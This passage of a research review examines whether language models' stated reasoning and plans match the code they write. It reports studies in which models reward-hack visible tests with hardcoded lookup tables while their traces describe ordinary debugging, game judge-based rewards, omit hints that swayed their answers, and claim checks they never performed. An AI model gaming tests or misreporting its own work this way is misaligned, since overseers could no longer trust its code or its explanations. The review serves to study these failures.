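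Yu and colleagues suggest that the model could learn many of these tasks without reasoning. On tasks where both scores ended low, training it to answer directly gave similar accuracy. The model could also learn to write a textbook program such as knapsack without reasoning, and the tests would then have little effect on its stated plan.

### A lookup table behind a debugging story

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) reports that a reward for passing tests produced a clear mismatch between plan and code. The researchers gave Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, faulty programs from coding contests along with some of the tests, and based the reward only on those visible tests. The model could fix the program or write a *lookup table* that recognised each test's input and returned the stored answer.

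In one example, the program was supposed to check whether a small grid appeared inside a larger one, but it read the wrong rows of the input and looped over the wrong range. The prompt included eight tests and a warning not to hardcode their inputs. After ordinary training, the model's trace identified unhandled cases, such as an empty list, and proposed sliding a window across the larger grid. But the model's program compared the input with the eight test inputs and returned "Yes" or "No" accordingly.

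During training, the pass rate on visible tests approached 100%, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Lookup tables became more common, but the traces almost never revealed them.

Jia and colleagues then tried four changes to how training updates the model's weights, leaving the reward unchanged. They wanted the answer to depend on the trace instead of directly on the prompt.

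| Training | Change to the update | Trace reveals the lookup table | Lookup tables persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Almost never | Yes |
| Gradient mask | Blocks learning through direct links from the prompt to the answer | Almost never | Yes |
| Update mask | Hides the prompt from the answer while calculating the update | Much more often | Yes |
| FACT | Disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt | Much more often | Yes |
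| CoT gradient | Lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the update | Much more often, and most consistently | Yes |

Three of the four changes made the shortcut more visible, but none stopped the model from using it. Hidden-test results levelled off at about the same point with every method. The larger Gemma3-12B showed the same pattern.

The main measure counted a trace as revealing the shortcut if it contained code for a lookup table. In the grid example, the model trained with CoT gradient writes in its trace that the old program mishandles empty and badly formatted input, then offers a "corrected version" that is a lookup table. Someone who reads the code will find the shortcut, but the sentences around it describe ordinary debugging. A language model that judged whether the traces revealed the strategy gave similar results, and for CoT-gradient training it judged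 that nearly all traces accompanying lookup-table solutions revealed it.

The shortcut persisted because it still earned the full reward. Adding a consistency term wouldn't remove it, since a model could state a plan to store the eight answers, store them, and get full marks for agreement. To discourage lookup tables, the developers would need to score the program on inputs the model wasn't given.

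### Learning to skip a step

Models can also learn to disregard their written steps without any reinforcement learning. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained tiny networks from scratch to predict the next token in worked arithmetic. A typical example was:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. The researchers added two kinds of error to the training data. With probability ε₁, they replaced one of the first two numbers in the question with a random number. With probability ε₂, they replaced the first number in the middle step, as in 2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 → 96. The final answer was always correct for the original question.

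A network can predict the answer from the middle step, which gives the right answer about 1 − ε₂ of the time, or directly from the question, which gives the right answer about 1 − ε₁ of the time. If the middle steps contain more errors than the questions, predicting directly from the question is more accurate.

With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, a three-layer network went through both stages. It first learned to use the middle step and reached about 90% accuracy. For a time, it then became uncertain whenever the question and the step disagreed. Finally, it learned to calculate the answer from the question and reached about 99%. The middle step still appeared in its output but no longer determined the answer.

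With both error rates at 0.1, the network was still in the uncertain phase when training ended after 62,500 updates. With ε₁ at 0.1 and ε₂ at 0.01, it kept using the middle step.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with question error rates of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and with step error rates from 0.001 to 0.9. They tested each trained network for skipping by replacing a number in its middle step and checking whether the answer changed. They also counted how often the network wrote a wrong step but a right answer. Both signs of skipping stayed near zero until the step error rate passed a threshold, then rose sharply. The threshold depended on the question error rate and was higher than it, so the networks kept using the step even when skipping it would have been slightly more accurate.

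The researchers attribute this delay to a tendency to learn simpler rules, since getting the answer takes one operation from the middle step and two from the question. When they made the questions harder, the networks began to skip the middle step only at higher error rates. A five-layer network switched to skipping it much faster than the three-layer one. The outcome also varied with the random seed, so the task alone doesn't determine the thresholds.

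Something similar could happen in programming if the explanations in a model's training data are often outdated or wrong while the programs beside them usually work. The model could then predict the code better from the request than from the explanation, which would produce plans that the code doesn't use. But the experiment involved one step of arithmetic and networks far smaller than any coding model, so it shows how this mismatch could arise but doesn't measure how often it does.

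It also suggests training on clean examples should help. The gains Lu and colleagues got from training on PatternBench examples can't confirm this, because their match rate doesn't measure agreement with a plan.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

Several training methods add a reward for the reasoning itself. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards reasoning traces that a second model rates highly. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceLift, which rewards plans that help another model write working code. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeThinker, which rewards a model for correctly tracking what a given program does. The table shows average scores on each study's own benchmarks, so the rows aren't comparable.

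| Method and model | Untrained | Comparison method | New method | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% (tests only) | 58.5% | Working programs |
| TraceLift, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 52.3% (tests only) | 54.9% | Working programs |
| TraceLift, Llama3.1-8B | 25.8% | 32.5% (tests only) | 34.5% | Working programs |
| TraceLift, Qwen3-4B | 64.7% | 65.9% (tests only) | 68.3% | Working programs |
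| CodeThinker, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.4% | 79.2% (best earlier method) | 82.6% | Correctly predicted outputs |

"Untrained" means before the additional training. All three methods improved correctness, but none of these scores shows whether a program implemented its plan.

**ReCode.** To train the model that rates the traces, Fan and colleagues had a larger model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce improved and deliberately damaged versions. The rating model learned to prefer the better version in each pair. The reward for an answer is:

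R = format + pass + pass × quality

The format term is 1 if the answer is laid out correctly, and quality is a rating between 0 and 1 that counts only if the program passes its tests. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. When every answer passes, a reward based only on tests is the same for all of them, but the quality ratings can still differ.

Fan and colleagues say that this rule enforces consistency between the reasoning and the solution, but the rating model reads only the problem and the reasoning, not the program. A well-written plan for a two-dimensional table would earn a high rating even if the program used a single row, as long as the program passed.

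Fan and colleagues checked agreement elsewhere in the project, using a prompt with separate questions about whether the reasoning is sound and whether the code implements it. The possible verdicts are "flawed reasoning, faithfully implemented", "sound reasoning, faithfully implemented" and a third for code that doesn't follow the reasoning. They used these checks to filter data, not to calculate the reward.

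Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote 44,000 answers to contest problems, and 33,146 remained after the researchers removed those in which GPT-4o-mini judged the plan and code inconsistent. This suggests that plans and code disagree roughly 25% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched human ones on 91 of 100 sampled answers.

Among the remaining answers, programs that followed sound reasoning passed 27% of the time, and those that followed flawed reasoning passed 23%. The difference is statistically significant, but it's surprisingly small if the judge was right about which reasoning was flawed and whether the code followed it. Of the 8,184 programs that passed, the judge classified 62% as following flawed reasoning. The judge may have counted many harmless flaws, or missed cases in which the code corrected the plan.

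**TraceLift.** This method divides the work between two models. A planner writes the reasoning, and a second model, the executor, writes the program. Training changes only the planner. Its reward is:

R = 0.5 × pass + 0.5 × quality × (p₁ − p₀)

p₁ is the executor's success rate with the plan and p₀ is its success rate without one, each normally estimated from three attempts. Suppose the executor succeeds once in three attempts without a plan and three times with it. If the plan's quality rating is 0.9 and the scored program passes, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.8. A plan that makes no difference to the executor earns nothing from the second term, however well written it is, and a harmful plan lowers the reward.

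The difference p₁ − p₀ in the reward is a small causal test of whether the plan helps the program pass, because it compares the same model's results with and without the plan. It doesn't test whether the program follows the plan. For example, a plan to use a table could help by pointing out an awkward case, even if the executor then wrote a program that used a single row. Han and colleagues don't report how often the executor used the planned algorithm.

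**CodeThinker.** Here the model receives a finished program and an input, and has to predict the output. It divides the program into blocks and writes down the variables' values after each one. The training software runs the real program and compares the values. The reward for the trace is:

process = 2 × (Σₜ wₜ × δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δₜ) / (Σₜ wₜ)

δₜ is 1 if the model gets block t right and 0 if it doesn't, and wₜ gives more weight to complicated blocks. Because the formula multiplies the δ values together, one mistake removes the credit for every later block. A correct final answer earns 2 more points, but only if the whole trace is correct. For a program with four equally weighted blocks, a model that goes wrong at the third earns 1 point out of a possible 4, even if its final answer is right.

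Qin and colleagues measured agreement between the model's trace and the execution of a program it was given. After training, the average share of blocks the model completed before its first mistake rose from 14.6% to 55.1%. Some of that gain may come from learning the required format, which the original model had not practised.

Even after training, many correct answers came with faulty traces. The model predicted 82.6% of outputs correctly, but at most 55.1% of its traces can have been entirely correct, or the average share of correct blocks would have been higher. If both figures cover the same answers, at least 27% of answers were right despite an error or formatting fault in the trace.

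Training the model to follow programs accurately barely affected its ability to write code. Its average score on code-generation benchmarks rose from 72.23% to 72.36%. The study didn't test whether the training made the model better at describing its own code.

### Learning to please the judge

Rewarding a model for consistency between its stated plan and its code requires a way to measure that consistency, usually a second model that acts as a judge. Training might then teach the first model to write whatever the judge scores highly, which could make its plans more convincing without making them more accurate.

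ReCode provides direct evidence of this risk. When Fan and colleagues added the quality rating to the reward whether or not the program passed, the average rating rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps, while performance on contest problems stagnated. Scaling the rating by the share of tests passed also worked less well than counting it only when the program passed every test. Similarly, in TraceLift, removing the term for how much the plan helped the executor lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score to 51.6%, below the 52.3% it reached with tests alone.

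The judges are also unreliable. Fan and colleagues tested their rating model on 219 pairs of good and flawed reasoning that two of the researchers had checked by hand. The model chose the better reasoning 62.6% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 63.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

The full versions of both methods, however, beat training on tests alone. With ReCode's normal reward, the ratings rose slowly and stayed moderate while the programs improved. This shows that requiring programs to pass the tests can prevent the worst exploitation, at least over the training runs tested. But the requirement doesn't stop a model from writing a persuasive plan above a working program that uses a different algorithm.

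Yu and colleagues report a more encouraging result. When they added rewards for both of their scores, the scores improved and the models matched the accuracy of ordinary training. The first score measures how the model's own answer changes as the trace gets longer, so it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the text. However, they rewarded the same scores they reported, so an independent test, such as editing the reasoning, would be stronger evidence. A small amount of training on good traces before the reinforcement learning also improved both scores, without rewarding either.

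If developers rewarded agreement between plan and code directly, a model could raise its score in unhelpful ways. It could write vaguer plans, since "process the items efficiently" fits almost any program. It could add comments that repeat the plan, which might persuade a judge that reads the code. It could also stick to a poor plan when silently changing it would have produced better code. A fair evaluation would therefore need a different judge from the one used in training, human checks on a sample, and a measure of how specific the plans were.

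Training software could check some claims without a judge by comparing a program's measured complexity with the stated one. For the one-row knapsack program, this could expose as false a claim that memory grows as n × W. The measurements would introduce their own errors, and the reward would have to require a complexity claim in every answer, or a model could avoid the penalty by leaving it out.

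## What an inconsistency shows about faithfulness

When a program doesn't use the method its plan described, it is tempting to conclude that the model didn't reason in the way it said. Written out, the argument is:

1. The model's text says that the program uses method A.
2. The program uses method B.
3. So the stated reasoning did not produce the program, and the statement is unfaithful.

*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) argues that whenever a model's explanation is inconsistent with its behaviour, the model "must have followed a different internal reasoning process".

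If the model had carried out method A perfectly and done nothing else, the program would use A. The plan therefore can't fully explain a program that uses a different method. But the difference could come from a mistake in writing the code, and a plan that a model carries out badly has still influenced the result.

### Where the argument fails

Suppose a plan for 0/1 knapsack specifies a single row and a downward loop, and the model writes code that uses a single row but loops upward. The code doesn't match the plan, but the plan may still be the only reason the code uses a single row.

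A model can also change its method as part of its reasoning. If it begins a trace with a table and openly settles on a single row, comparing the program with the opening would show a mismatch, even though the trace records how the model got from one method to the other. A fair comparison would use the last method the model settles on in the trace.

Changes that the text doesn't acknowledge are harder to judge. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and later uses 13 without mentioning a correction. They count this as unfaithful because anyone who followed the written steps literally would get a different answer. The text does omit the correction, but once the model has written 13, later steps can depend on it, just as code can follow a revised method that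 the text never announced.

Many statements in a programming answer, such as the running time, describe the program rather than the model's reasoning. A wrong running time is therefore inaccurate, but it can't be an unfaithful report of that reasoning.

### Matching the program and producing it

Whether a statement matches the program and whether the stated reasoning helped produce the program are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

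| | The stated reasoning helped produce the program | The stated reasoning played no part |
|---|---|---|
| The statement matches the program | The plan calls for a single row, and the code keeps one. Given a plan for a table, the model would have written a table. | The plan calls for merge sort, and the code is merge sort. The model would have written the same code with no plan, or with a plan for heap sort. |
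| The statement doesn't match the program | The plan calls for a single row and a downward loop. The code keeps a single row because of the plan, but the loop runs upward. | The plan describes a table, but the code keeps a single row. The model would have written the same code whatever the plan said. |

Reading the code is enough to choose the row of this table, but choosing the column takes an experiment, such as editing the plan and generating the code again. The merge sort answer is the easiest to misjudge, because its plan accurately describes the code and nothing in the transcript suggests that the model could have written the code without it.

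A summary written after the code can't have caused it, but the reason given in the summary may have. If a tight memory limit led the model to use a single row, a summary that gives this reason is faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* makes the more general point that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, made a similar comparison for questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general knowledge. Two experts labelled 1,183 reasoning traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 790 traces that led to correct answers, 185 (23%) were unfaithful. Unfaithfulness was more common among the 393 that led to wrong answers, but 189 of those (48%) were still faithful. The experts couldn't observe the models' computation, so they relied on visible signs,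 most often a skipped step, which shows that the text is incomplete but not necessarily that it is unfaithful.

### Influences that models don't mention

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced a more direct test. They added an irrelevant cue to the prompt, then checked whether it changed the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. In one version, which Barez and colleagues describe, they reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on reasoning tasks.

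*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models that write long reasoning traces. It used six kinds of hint, including an answer attributed to an expert and one placed in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models and examined 10,276 cases in which the hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

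Measured faithfulness can depend as much on the judging method as on the model being tested. For hints that cited a professor, a procedure that began with a keyword search found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases, while a model used to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint found it in 53.9%. The two methods can give different results because a trace can mention the professor's opinion and still present the answer as the model's own work.

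Young also searched the traces and final answers separately for words related to the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets the difference as suppression, though a brief final answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

### The same answer to opposite questions

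Models can also favour an answer when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions. A pair might ask whether film A came out later than film B, and then whether film B came out later than film A, so the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. Sometimes a model tended to give the same answer to both questions and justified each answer separately.

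For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no 198 times out of 200, and in one trace it explained that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern. The same reasoning should have led it to answer yes when they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it answered no 126 times out of 200. This time, it argued in one trace that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

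The researchers collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the model leaned towards the wrong answer across similar questions. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Earlier versions of the study reported 3.2% to 19.6%, but stricter filtering of ambiguous questions lowered the figures.

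Even a clear contradiction doesn't prove that either justification is unfaithful. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, and each trace could then correctly report the reasoning behind its own answer. Among models with enough flagged pairs to analyse, a median of 52% of those pairs had inconsistent facts but no change of argument, which fits this explanation. A median of 18% had a change of argument but no inconsistent facts, which is much harder to explain by recall. The bias was also partly detectable in models' internal states before the reasoning began.

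### What carries over to programming

None of these experiments asked for a program, so we can't assume the same rates for code, but the omissions do seem to occur with code too. In Narula and colleagues' experiments, team names and other irrelevant details changed the choice of algorithm, so they work much like hints. Visible tests can also act as hints because they contain correct outputs. After ordinary training, the small Gemma models that learned to write lookup tables from such tests almost never revealed it in their traces.

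The reversed questions need more adaptation, because merge sort for one request and heap sort for a reworded one don't contradict each other. Both programs sort the list. The model's stated reasons can still conflict, for instance if the reason each time is that the chosen method uses less memory than the other.

Arcuschin and colleagues studied models' solutions to university-level competition mathematics problems, keeping only those with correct final answers to separate unfaithful reasoning from ordinary mistakes. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which an equation had whole-number solutions. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The trace contains no such examination. Similarly, a model could write code that passes its tests and claim to have checked all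 the boundary cases when it had checked only one.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues use findings like these to argue that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models. They attribute the problem partly to networks doing many things in parallel while text presents one step at a time. A written chain can therefore describe at most one of several routes to an answer. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a one when it had added along two parallel paths.

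By their demanding standard, reasoning is faithful only if it is sound, the answer depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant causes. A plan that correctly reports a flawed method is therefore unfaithful because the method is flawed, but it could be faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests don't distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. Any text short enough to read must leave out some of the computation, but what it includes may still be true. Barez and colleagues partly concede this by accepting that a chain of thought can give enough insight without matching the computation step for step.

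Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint test on three small models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it in at least 80% of cases. When they replaced the reasoning that had failed this test with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% in one. They also trained the models to forget individual steps of this reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

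They also measured whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled answers that the hint changed, c is the number of those whose reasoning mentions the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The formula gives the chance that at least one of k answers mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hinted answer was marked in metadata or with black squares, increasing k barely raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

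This is the weakest part of Zaman and Srivastava's case. The score can't fall as k grows, and it can be high even if the model rarely mentions the hint. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its answers to each question would score about 0.9 after 16 attempts, but a user who asked once would usually get an answer that didn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if mentions were random, the score would have risen similarly for every kind of hint. But random mentions could be so rare for one kind of hint that the score would stay near zero after 16 attempts.

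The measurement also depends on an inaccurate judge. Of the mentions it reported, 36% were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. They didn't run this check on faithful@k, where more attempts give the judge more chances to report a false mention.

Their best evidence comes from splitting the effect of a hint in two. If p is the probability of the hinted answer:

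direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(question without hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(question without hint, reasoning written under the hint) − p(question without hint, original reasoning)

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. So the hint changed the reasoning, and the reasoning changed the answer. Larger models showed the same effect in several settings, but not all. For Qwen3-32B, reasoning written under a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

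This evidence is consistent with Barez and colleagues' position, because reasoning can pass on an influence without mentioning it. Suppose a model is given a file called `knapsack_1d.py` and its stated plan is to use a single row "to keep the code simple". The code follows the plan, so part of the file name's effect passes through the plan. But if someone renamed the file, the model might write a table instead, and the plan contains no hint of that. Barez and colleagues cover such cases by distinguishing causal reasoning, which affects the answer, from faithful reasoning, which must also report the relevant steps.

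No explanation can list every cause, so failing a test that requires this reveals little about any particular explanation. Checking whether an explanation contains a false reason is more useful. A plan that says only "I will use a single row" is incomplete because it leaves out the file name. A plan that adds "because the memory limit is tight" is false if the model would have written the same program without the limit. A hint test treats the two plans alike because both leave out the file name, but varying the memory limit would distinguish them.

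### Explaining one program and predicting the next

That experiment checks an explanation against what the model does in other circumstances. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation *output-consistent* if it fits the output it explains, and *process-consistent* if it also fits what the model does with similar inputs, so that people can use it to predict the model's outputs for those inputs.

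*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) reproduces one of their examples, from an early version of GPT-4. The model translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese with the masculine noun *médico*, and explained that the masculine is usually the default when the English doesn't specify gender. It then listed professions whose default is feminine, including teacher. In a new session, it translated "teacher" with the masculine *professor* and again cited a masculine default. Each explanation fits its translation, but anyone relying on the list would have predicted the feminine *professora*.

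The inconsistency can appear even when every answer is correct. In an example from *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024), a model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can, then says that penguins can't.

If a plan describes a table and the program keeps a single row, the plan is not output-consistent. If the closing summary states that the program keeps a single row because memory is tight, the summary is output-consistent, whatever the plan said. Whether it is also process-consistent depends on what the model writes when memory is plentiful, which a switch of method under one set of conditions can't show. An explanation can still be useful for prediction despite one mismatch. "I use a table unless memory is tight" might correctly predict 19 programs out of 20 and fail only on this one.

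Random variation between runs complicates the test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes only 5–15% of the unfaithfulness it measured to this variation. It also notes that a perfectly faithful model would report such uncertainty, and that the models it tested never did. By that standard, a model that keeps a single row in 60% of its knapsack programs would have to say that it could easily have written a table.

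*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) comes close to comparing a stated algorithm with a program. The researchers asked models to continue number sequences and, in a separate prompt, to state the rule behind them, then checked whether the rule produced the continuation. A sequence such as 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the gaps grow by one. GPT-4 was more consistent than text-davinci-003. Most models overestimated their own consistency, but GPT-4 underestimated it.

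The rule and the continuation came from separate prompts, so neither could influence the other. A model that stated the doubling rule and continued with 7 might have had no settled preference. In a programming answer, the plan is already in the input when the model writes the code, so a mismatch is more surprising.

Developers can also train models for this kind of agreement. *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats faithful self-explanation as consistency between what a model says about a class of requests and what it does with a particular one. For code, a developer could ask the model which method it uses when memory is limited, and separately ask it to write a program under a tight memory limit. Training could then make the two agree by correcting the description or by changing the code to match it.

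Even perfect process consistency would not establish faithfulness. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that many tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency instead, because they compare outputs with other outputs without examining the computation. For example, someone who believed Haiku's description of carrying would correctly predict its answers to any sums it gets right, but would be wrong about how it adds.
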